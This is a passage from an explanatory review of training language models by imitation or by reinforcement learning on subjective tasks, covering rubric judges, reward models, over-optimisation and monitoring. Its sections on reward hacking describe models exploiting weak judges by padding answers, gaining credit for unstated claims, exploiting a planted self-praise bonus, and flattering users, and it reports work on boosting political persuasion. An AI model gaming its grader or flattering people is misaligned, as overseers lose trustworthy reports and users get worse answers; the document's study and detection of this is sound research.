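| Native Reasoning Training | token probabilities weighted by −log p₀ | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

(For the two Llama models, these published averages are about two points higher than the plain mean of the nine published scores, but the ranking is the same either way.)

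JEPO scored below SFT on two of the three models, and every earlier method did so on the smallest. But Wang and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods themselves, and they used the simple JEPO formula, which Tang and colleagues had already found weaker than the version with several traces. The gains over SFT also vary widely by task. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Native Reasoning Training scored 76 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 29 for SFT, but only 59.0 on following instructions, compared with 58.3. Part of the gap presumably comes simply from letting the model think before it answers, since the SFT training data contained no traces.

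Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with RL that used a trained grader, not with SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, their 8-billion-parameter model started at 59.8 per cent and reached 67.2 with VeriFree and 65.9 with the grader. They write that JEPO consistently does worse than RL with a grader. In Tang and colleagues' own tests on mathematics, however, the version of JEPO with several traces roughly matched RL with an exact check.

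Tang and colleagues found that JEPO reached a lower loss than SFT on new proofs, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't grade the proofs their models wrote, because even the best models were poor at judging proofs. The LIMA experiments showed that loss on new examples is weak evidence of quality.

### Tests on stories

Almost all of these results come from tasks with a right answer. VeriFree was tested on multiple-choice exams and mathematics, and Wang and colleagues' nine benchmarks all have fixed answers or automatic checks. Proofs are hard to grade, but they are either right or wrong. The evidence on subjective tasks comes mainly from experiments with stories.

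In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained models to plan the next chapter of a novel. They collected 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They used 22 for training and four for the final test. The model receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next chapter. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then computes the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan.

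The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity. It is 0 for a fall of less than 0.05 per cent, 0.5 for a fall of up to 1 per cent, 0.9 for a fall of between 1 and 2 per cent, and 1 for anything larger. A plan that lowers perplexity from 10 to 9.85 therefore gets 0.9. Before training, the average plan from the 7-billion-parameter model made the real chapter slightly less predictable, so even a small fall is an improvement. Training changes only the planner, while the frozen copy writes the chapters.

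People then compared chapters in pairs. On almost every measure, they preferred chapters written from the trained plans to those from untrained models and from a model fine-tuned directly on the training chapters. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy. This is the best evidence that the approach works on a subjective task, because the judges were people and the reward was not based on their ratings. The fine-tuned model was a fairly weak baseline, though, because there were only 1,004 training chapters, and Gurung and Lapata report that fine-tuning directly on them soon led to overfitting.

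*NOVER* covers a narrower kind of story, written to explain social situations to autistic children. A judge model passed 51 per cent of the stories from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method, 38 per cent when the model was trained with SFT instead, and 33 per cent when it was told to think first without either kind of training. Thinking alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. However, the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had far more training of other kinds, scored 68 per cent. On a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding, *NOVER* and SFT differed by 1.6 points, or two questions out of 128.

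SFT clearly beat *NOVER* on one task, where some questions about a conversation rested on a false premise and the right response was to decline to answer. For example, the model might be asked what a character thought of a film when she had missed the discussion of it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 30 per cent after SFT and 23 per cent after *NOVER*. *NOVER* trains only on text that the model writes itself, so it has few refusals to reinforce if the model hardly ever declines. JEPO might have done better, because its SFT part trains directly on the known-good refusals.

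The same researchers also tried the method in reverse. The model wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward was the probability that the assessment would be a fixed rubric. The story replaced the reasoning trace, and training used no example stories. The score rose from 51 to 64 per cent, and people who compared 100 examples preferred the new stories on all six of the rubric's criteria. The result is encouraging, but rewarding a story for how well a rubric's description of a good story seems to fit it is close to using the model as a judge.

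### Sampling traces with the answer in view

A model that hasn't seen the comedian's joke may have to write many traces before one leads anywhere near it. One shortcut is to train a helper model that sees both the prompt and the joke and suggests traces that could have connected them. The ideal helper would suggest each trace as often as it appears among the original model's attempts that end in the comedian's joke. In the two-trace example, it would pick the trace about queues ten times out of eleven. The bound, which subtracts a penalty for traces that the original model was unlikely to write, would then equal the true value of −2.21.

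In practice, a helper that has seen the joke may just quote it in the trace or neatly explain why it is funny, because those traces are the easiest to write. A model trained to imitate them learns to justify an existing joke, but in use it has to reason before there is a joke. In theory the penalty should prevent this, since a model that hasn't seen the joke would be about as unlikely to write it in the trace as in the answer. But a language model that is just prompted with the answer applies no such penalty. JEPO avoids the problem because the model writes every trace without seeing the answer. Tang and colleagues also wanted to avoid training a second large model.

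### Backpropagating through vectors

The LessWrong essay instead proposes building the reasoning trace from vectors rather than tokens, which removes the obstacle that makes RL necessary. When a model picks a token for its trace, a tiny change to the model's weights changes that token's probability but not the token already picked, so the error on the joke can't travel back into the reasoning. If the trace consists of vectors, a tiny change to the weights shifts every vector a little, which shifts the probability of the joke, so the error can travel back. Engineers call this backpropagation through time and have long used it to train recurrent networks, an older design that also feeds its own output back into itself.

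Training is difficult because the training signal passes through every reasoning step and changes size at each one. If each step shrinks the signal by 10 per cent, about 0.003 per cent is left after 100 steps, and the model learns almost nothing about the early reasoning. If each step enlarges it by 10 per cent, it becomes nearly 14,000 times larger and training fails. Rescaling the signal at each step can help, and some recurrent networks are designed to preserve it. The essay accepts that these repairs may fail, in which case it claims only that the recipe would be good if it worked. Another difficulty is that the decision to stop thinking is all or nothing, although a developer can fix the number of steps or weight the outcomes by the probability of continuing.

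Commenters on the essay noted that policy gradients, the technique behind JEPO's trace part, can minimize the same loss with traces in ordinary text. The essay's author agreed but expected policy gradients to need many more examples, because each trace gets only one number as feedback. One commenter replied that backpropagation saves computing power but not necessarily examples, and might overfit more. Neither side had an experiment to settle the question. Text traces also remain readable, which matters for safety.

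The closest test on stories combines the two approaches. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) adds a small module that lets a model replace some of its written reasoning with vectors. The paper trains the module by backpropagating through several vector steps at a time and trains the rest of the model with RL. On planning chapters and spotting plot holes, RL with text traces gave the best results, but the hybrid achieved 69 to 96 per cent of that improvement and generated about 70 per cent fewer tokens at inference. The hybrid also beat several other methods of reasoning in vectors.

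### When a thousand answers are equally good

All these methods reward a trace for making one particular answer more likely, which may be the wrong goal for creative work. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good story ideas and the known-good answer uses one of them at random. If the model leaves the choice open in its trace, it gives each idea a probability of 0.001, and the reward is log 0.001, or −6.9. If it chooses one idea in the trace, it might give that idea a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999. The reward is then −0.1 in the 1 in 1,000 cases where the chosen idea matches the known-good answer and −9.2 in the rest. The average is about −9.2, so the model gets a lower reward on average for choosing an idea than for leaving the choice open.

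The reward therefore penalises the model for committing to one idea, although much of planning a story is choosing an idea and working it out. Training should still teach the model what good stories have in common, because a reasoning trace that rules out bad ideas makes all the good ones more likely. But training would favour traces that make general remarks about tone and structure over traces that settle on a specific twist.

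This fault comes from the bound rather than the original objective. If the model commits to a different idea each time, its overall probability for each idea is still 0.001, so the true value is −6.9 whether it commits or not. Averaging over several traces before taking the logarithm would fix this, but only with thousands of traces. With four committed traces, the number that Tang and colleagues usually sampled, the average is still −9.2. The essay's vector recipe has the same problem if the trace involves no random choice, because the model then can't commit to a different idea each time.

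VeriFree's reward doesn't penalise a trace for committing to one idea, because the average probability of the known-good idea is 0.001 whether or not the trace commits. But when it does commit, nearly all the reward comes from the one time in 1,000 that its idea matches, which makes learning very slow. The reward also favours the most common idea. If one idea appears twice as often as the others in the training set, the model earns the highest average reward by choosing it every time, which makes it much less useful for tasks that need variety, such as writing jokes.

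Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that the problem is smaller in practice. One reference answer was enough to train strong reasoning even where a question had several valid answers, and adding other correct answers to a set of mathematics problems improved the results only slightly. But the extra answers were different ways to write the same value, such as 8/5 and 1.6, so a trace that reached one of them would usually make the others more likely too. This may not hold for stories, since two good ones may have almost nothing in common.

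Even in mathematics, a model's answers can improve without the reference answers becoming more probable. Tang and colleagues trained a model by RL, using an exact check of its answers, on problems whose answers are often long expressions. Its accuracy on new problems rose, but the probability it gave to the reference answers did not. They suggest that it had learned to write correct answers that differed from the references.

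The chapter experiment partly avoided the problem by giving the model a synopsis of the real next chapter. The synopsis was about 7 per cent as long as the chapter and fixed the main events, which left far fewer than 1,000 possible ideas. A developer could do the same for airport jokes by adding the comedian's topic and angle to each training prompt. The model would then get useful feedback on how to develop an idea, but it would need another way to learn to find ideas.

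## Reinforcement learning with a grader, and how the grader fails

A grader can help a model learn to find ideas, because it can reward any good joke, even one no comedian wrote. The developer first has to build the grader, either by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of answers or by writing a rubric for a judge model. The loop of sampling, scoring and updating is the same with either kind of grader.

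### Fitting a reward model

Most people find it easier to say which of two jokes is funnier than to mark jokes consistently, so developers usually collect comparisons. The reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank competitors, turns two such numbers into the chance that people prefer one answer:

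P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Training minimises −log P for the answer that people chose. If people chose joke A and the reward model scored it one point above joke B, the loss is 0.31. If the model scored it one point below, the loss is 1.31.

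The formula assumes that all raters share one scale. If half the raters love puns and the other half prefer dry observations, the best fit gives both kinds of joke the same score, which doesn't match either group's taste.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size, and that they kept improving with more data after that. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for telling a joke. He also warned that a model soon learns to game such a score, and later experiments support this warning.

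### Writing a rubric for a judge model

A rubric splits an overall impression into parts that a judge model can check one at a time. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a strong language model reads a reference answer to each question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria a new answer meets, and then

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

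Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a named pitfall earns 0.9. For example, the rubric for the airport prompt might have two essential criteria (the joke is about airports, the punchline is surprising), one optional criterion (it has fewer than 40 words) and one pitfall (it relies on the old complaint about airline food). A short, surprising airport joke about airline food misses only the 0.9 for the pitfall, so it scores 2.3 out of 3.2, or 0.72. The judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights. This method gave the best results overall.

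Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. They compared rubrics with a judge that only marked each answer out of ten. Rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the larger gain may come from the model learning what that judge tends to score highly. The exam result is less exposed to this problem, but the exam is graded exactly, so it isn't a subjective task.

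Known-good answers were also useful for building the grader. In a smaller HealthBench experiment, models scored 32.0 per cent when trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, 35.9 per cent on rubrics written with one, and 34.8 per cent on rubrics written by human experts. A generic rubric used for every prompt did poorly because it missed what each question needed.

Carefully constructed rubrics also help on writing tasks. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose 15 to 20 criteria for each writing request, merge the overlapping ones into 5 to 8, and describe what an answer at each score level looks like. On WritingBench, where scores run from 0 to 1, models trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher than models trained with rubrics produced in one step.

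### A rubric that changes during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the successor most relevant to subjective tasks, because its main test is short fiction. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a judge to compare answers in pairs. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a joke that beats two of the three others in its group gets 0.67. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so the reward changes before the model can learn to exploit it fully.

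This only works if a model can judge stories better than it can write them. To test that, Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories for the same prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. This is direct evidence of a generation-verification gap in fiction, at least as judged by GPT-5.2.

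After training with the changing rubric, the smaller model's stories beat the starting model's in 73.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's comparisons on a benchmark called FictionBench. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories 70.5 per cent of the time, which is the most convincing figure because no human ratings went into the reward. Training with a fixed rubric gave 57.5 per cent on FictionBench and stopped helping after a few hundred steps, whereas the changing rubric kept helping past 1,000. But the changing rubric's lead depends on the benchmark. On a second writing benchmark, which gives absolute marks, the two methods nearly tied at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training.

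### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how training against an imperfect grader goes wrong. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the public. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to fit smaller reward models. They then trained a writer against a smaller model and used the large one to measure true quality. True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. A simple formula fitted the results:

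true reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's reward is zero. The constants a and b depend on the grader: a is roughly how useful its scores are at the start, and b is roughly how quickly they become misleading.

The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d, so the true reward peaks where ln d = (a − b)/b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d ≈ 10.3, where the true reward is 3.1. It falls back to zero at d ≈ 28, and any further training leaves the model worse than when it started.

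By the same formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At x times the best distance, the model keeps a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. It keeps 85 per cent at half the best distance and 61 per cent at twice the best distance. At about 2.7 times the best distance, no gain is left.

Larger reward models had a lower b and almost the same a. In the example, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 10 to 20 and raises the best true reward from 3.1 to 5.0, so spending more on the grader can improve results considerably. A larger writer gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance. The drift penalty worked only as early stopping. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but true quality at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result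 may depend on their training settings.

A developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because a and b are unknown for a new grader. Gao and colleagues also didn't find an equally clean rule for how the constants change with the number of comparisons, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Some methods leave out the reward model and train the writer directly on comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

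Rubrics fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 over the last 200 of 600 steps, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5 to about 46. Strictness alone could explain why Sonnet's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

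Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step and grade every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores stay comparable. Dropping half the criteria raised the late average from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science. The peaks hardly changed on medicine (31.5 against 31.2) and rose by about two points on science. The method therefore mostly slows the decline, and a developer who already stops near the peak will gain less from it. Another remedy is to average several reward models. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training.

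### How much a cheap grader can recover

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied what to do when expert judgement is good but scarce. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics given in a few words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Opus 4.5 judging the plans. These models wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored it from 0 to 100.

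RL directly on the expert's marks raised the average mark by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. This took around 100,000 graded answers, far more than human experts could read, so Ye and Benton used the result as a ceiling. They then replaced the expert with an untuned copy of the starting model, given the same grading instructions. Training against this grader recovered 8 per cent of the gain on stories (about 3 points) and 39 per cent on plans (about 7 points). Those were the best results before the expert's marks began to fall, usually within a few hundred steps.

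Ye and Benton repeatedly paused training to collect new expert critiques of the model's current answers, which they used to update the cheap grader. They mainly updated it either by putting the expert's standards into its instructions, for instance as a rubric, or by training it to reproduce the expert's critiques and marks. The table shows what share of the gain from training with the expert each grader recovered, and how many times fewer expert-graded answers it needed.

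| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned copy of the starting model | 8% | 39% |
| Same model with rubrics based on critiques | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but did no better than the untuned grader on plans. In both settings, nearly all the benefit came in the first round. Ye and Benton think that once a model has trained against a grader, new instructions no longer correct the grader's judgement very well. Retraining the grader worked much better.

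Ye and Benton call the retraining "supervised fine-tuning", which could mislead a reader choosing between imitation and RL, because it trains the grader to imitate an expert's judgements while the writer still learns by RL. They did not test imitation for the writer, which would have meant training Qwen to reproduce stories written by Opus.

Their results are relevant to the LessWrong essay's complaint that each label for a reward model is a single number. A grader trained only on the expert's marks failed within 200 steps in every round. Graders trained on the written critiques without the marks did as well as graders trained on both. So people can give a grader much richer information than a score, and may not need to give a score at all.

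The grader also has to be trained on the writer's output as the writer learns. Ye and Benton restarted the writer from scratch and trained it against the graders from different rounds. Training against the second- and third-round graders recovered the full gain, but training against the first-round grader, which had been trained only on the starting model's stories, did not. So a developer can't rely only on ratings collected before the writer's training begins.

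Even the lightest schedule for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. At ten minutes each, the first batch would take a person 500 hours to write. LIMA used only 1,000 known-good answers, though writing a good story usually takes longer than criticising one.

The same Opus model supplied the target and measured success, so some of the 39 points may reflect features that Opus overrates. No human readers checked the stories. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. They acknowledge that real experts are less uniform than a model. Their ranking of the graders is more trustworthy than the size of the improvement.

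### Answers that win marks without being better

A weak judge gives credit for things that an answer doesn't contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and had three leading models check the training judge's decisions. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

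The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer never stated, or for a related idea in place of the right one. For instance, if a criterion requires a research plan to give and justify a sample size, a plan that gives only the number may get full credit. Splitting such criteria into separate checks should help with the first kind of error, which was the most common.

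A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the starting model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

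Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9 per cent to penalties for errors or unwanted content. A model can therefore earn most of the marks by writing more, and the trained model's answers did become longer and include more false claims. The evidence is correlational. All the judges were models, though they agreed with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other.

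The obvious remedy is to add more penalties, but they are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suspect that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes the trained model will make. A developer can instead read answers from partway through training and write penalties for the faults in them.

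Human graders make mistakes too. The crowd workers who rated the ChatGPT imitations highly often missed factual errors in the answers. For advice or research plans, a developer should give raters enough time and sources to check the claims, and include some answers with planted errors to see how many the raters catch.

### Flattery

When giving advice, a model can also score well by pleasing the reader. Someone who plans to leave a steady job to write comedy may rate an answer that calls the plan brave higher than one that asks about savings. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn the same preference, and RL will then strengthen it in the model being trained.

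The best recent evidence on how this develops comes from a controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; a different Wang from the one behind Native Reasoning Training). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge to which they had deliberately given a known weakness. The judge added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as good wishes to the reader or praise for the answer itself.

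The model scored 42.8 per cent on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. Training with a bonus for good wishes raised the score to only 43.2, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

The model found a weakness in the grader sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Flattery may be easy to find because helpful answers are often warm. However, the rewarded features, good wishes and self-praise, are only related to flattery, and the researchers chose the size of the bonus. The experiment shows what a biased grader can do to a model but doesn't measure how much real raters reward flattery.

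A developer can test for the bias by having the grader score the same advice with and without a compliment to the user. The developer can also change the user's stated opinion and check whether the grader then scores different advice higher. If either change affects the scores, the developer should correct the grader before using it for training, for instance by adding these pairs to the grader's own training data with the flattering version marked as no better.

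### Loss of variety

RL can also leave a model telling nearly the same joke every time, even when the grader is right that the joke is good. The cause lies in the training objective. With a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose two jokes are equally likely at the start and the grader consistently gives them 7 and 8. With β at 0.5, the higher-scoring joke ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. With no penalty, the ideal model would tell only the joke that scored 8, so a small but consistent preference in the grader can remove a good joke.

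Ye and Benton used no drift penalty for the stories, and long training made the outputs collapse towards a narrow set even with the expert as the grader. They had to choose a stopping point by hand. Yang and colleagues report that their model drifted towards template-like answers late in training, and that leaving out randomly chosen criteria preserved more variety. Motwani and colleagues report an entropy ratio of 0.93 with their changing rubric and 0.73 with a fixed one. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's text is, and a ratio of 1 would apparently mean no loss.

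Entropy is an imperfect measure of variety in creative work, because a model can phrase the same joke in many ways. A better check is to generate 20 jokes for one prompt and count the distinct premises. If the count falls during training, a developer can stop training earlier, strengthen the drift penalty or reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. That reward needs care, because the easiest way for a model to earn it is to write odd answers.

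### What to monitor

Because the training score can't reveal over-optimisation, a developer needs a fixed set of prompts outside the training data and several measurements that don't feed into the reward:

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Score from a stronger grader of a different model family, every 20 to 50 steps | It falls while the training score rises |
| Comparison with the starting model's answers, without the rubric | Judges begin to prefer the old answers |
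| Agreement between the training grader and an expert on current answers | It drops as training goes on |
| Average length, and number of false claims | Both rise together |
| Score for the same advice with and without a compliment | The compliment raises the score |
| Distinct ideas in 20 answers to one prompt | The number falls |

The developer should keep a copy of the model from each check, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They also found that measuring agreement between two graders reliably takes on the order of 1,000 graded answers. In some rounds the cheap grader still agreed somewhat with the expert while the expert's marks were falling, so positive agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are improving. People should also read a sample of answers at each check, since two models can miss the same faults.

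Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In their four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' score peaked, so developers have a reason to stop training when it stops shrinking. But the difference only measures how well the model has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

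## Comparisons of the two on the same subjective task

Building and monitoring a grader takes a lot of work, so it matters whether RL produces clearly better answers than imitation. Few researchers have tested this by training the same model both ways on one subjective task. Researchers usually report the combined result of SFT followed by RL, and Jiang and colleagues note that the field lacks a systematic comparison of the two stages. There is less to compare in fiction. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that researchers often fine-tune models to analyse stories but rarely to write them, because a correct annotation is easier to define than a good story.

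A fair comparison needs a final judge that didn't supply the rewards, good demonstrations to imitate, and similar resources for both methods. Each of the comparisons on summaries, research plans, persuasion and short stories fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In the best-known comparison, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's models summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They first fine-tuned models to imitate the short summaries that people had added to about 123,000 of their own posts. They then hired people to choose the better of two summaries, fitted a reward model to about 65,000 of these choices, and trained the fine-tuned models further with RL. The comparison is therefore between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

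The hired workers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times as large. For an RL model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was around 70 per cent. Some of the RL models' advantage came from length, since their summaries were longer and the workers tended to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length lowers the larger RL model's figure to about 65 per cent, and length explains about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

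People made the final judgements, so a high reward model score couldn't have produced this result by itself. However, they belonged to the same trained workforce whose choices had shaped the reward model, so RL had optimized for the judges' taste. A developer wants this if the workers share the users' taste.

The quality of the demonstrations is a bigger problem. The SFT models were trained to imitate short summaries that posters had written hastily at the end of their Reddit posts. The workers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45 per cent of the larger RL model's summaries, 20 per cent of the matching SFT model's and only 23 per cent of the posters' own. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half of its comparisons with them, so an SFT model that wins 43 per cent has done most of what it was trained to do.

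Stiennon and colleagues found a similar weakness in a standard set of news summaries made up of highlights from news sites. The workers rated the highlights 5.5 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.2. Most of that difference came from length, but the opening sentences still did slightly better after the researchers adjusted for it. Among the worst cases, they found highlights that left out a key point or added facts that weren't in the article. The RL model, which was trained only on Reddit posts, wrote news summaries almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned on the highlights.

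RL also used far more resources than SFT. RL on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of human work. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have put a similar amount of time into writing high-quality summaries for SFT, which they could not afford. Nobody knows how well SFT on such summaries would have done. At ten minutes each, 3,000 hours of work would have produced 18,000 of them, eighteen times as many answers as LIMA used.

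### Research plans

SFT did much worse in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a Meta-led study. The researchers had a language model, Llama-4-Maverick, read published papers and extract from each a research goal, a rubric for judging plans to reach it, and a reference plan. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, filtered the results and kept ten rubric items per goal. The machine-learning part of the collection has 6,872 training goals.

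During RL, the model being trained is given only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen Qwen model grades the plan using the goal, the rubric and the reference plan. For each rubric item, the grader checks for breaches of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness, weak justification or an overlooked flaw, and counts the item as satisfied only if it finds none. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan is too long or badly formatted.

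Goel and colleagues compared this with SFT on the reference plans, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked plans for goals outside the training set:

| Plans | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% |
| After SFT on the reference plans | 3.4% |
| After RL with a 4-billion-parameter grader and a drift penalty | 21.7% |
| After RL with a 30-billion-parameter grader and a drift penalty | 23.3% |
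| After RL with the larger grader and no drift penalty | 29.7% |
| The reference plans themselves | 24.1% |

The final judge was a different model from the grader, but it used the same kind of rubric and the same guidelines. The RL model had therefore been trained on grading similar to the final test, while the SFT model had only been trained on example answers. Goel and colleagues ran a better test of RL, in which 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from a larger model before and after RL training. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 per cent of the time, though they more often found the original model's plans feasible and clear. They did not judge any plans from an SFT model.

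The demonstrations were poor again. Llama-4-Maverick wrote them with access to both the paper and the rubric, yet its plans satisfied less than a quarter of the rubric items, and Goel and colleagues describe them as vague summaries that omit important details. Poor demonstrations can't fully explain the model's low score after SFT, because it scored far below both the demonstrations and its own starting point. The researchers found that it had copied the style of the reference plans, down to the same first word, but failed to meet requirements stated in the goal.

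Two features of the set-up may have made this worse. Llama had read the finished paper when it wrote the reference plans, but Qwen has to plan without it, so training on those plans may have taught Qwen to assert choices it had no way to work out. That would resemble the damage Gekhman and colleagues found when training answers contain unfamiliar facts. Goel and colleagues also picked the SFT model with the lowest loss on held-out plans, although held-out loss was a poor guide to quality in the LIMA experiments. Plans written by good researchers from the goal alone would be a much better test of imitation, but this study didn't include any.

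RL also had problems after about 120 steps. The Qwen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's began to diverge from them, and later plans contained unnecessary detail. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results with the larger model.

### Political persuasion

Persuasion can be measured directly by how far people change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

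The researchers tested two ways to make Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round of the experiment. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model selected the one to send.

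The reward model added 2.32 percentage points of attitude change on average. SFT added 0.26 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to GPT-4o's. Combining the two methods had no extra benefit.

Picking replies is not full RL, because the Llama model's weights never change and the reward model can only select from the arguments in the candidates. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between best-of-N output and the original model's output as log N − (N − 1)/N. For 12 candidates this is about 1.6 per reply, compared with 14 and 18 for their two main RL models. The persuasion result is therefore good evidence for the value of a reward model, but it doesn't cover the heavier optimisation that RL applies or the over-optimisation that can follow.

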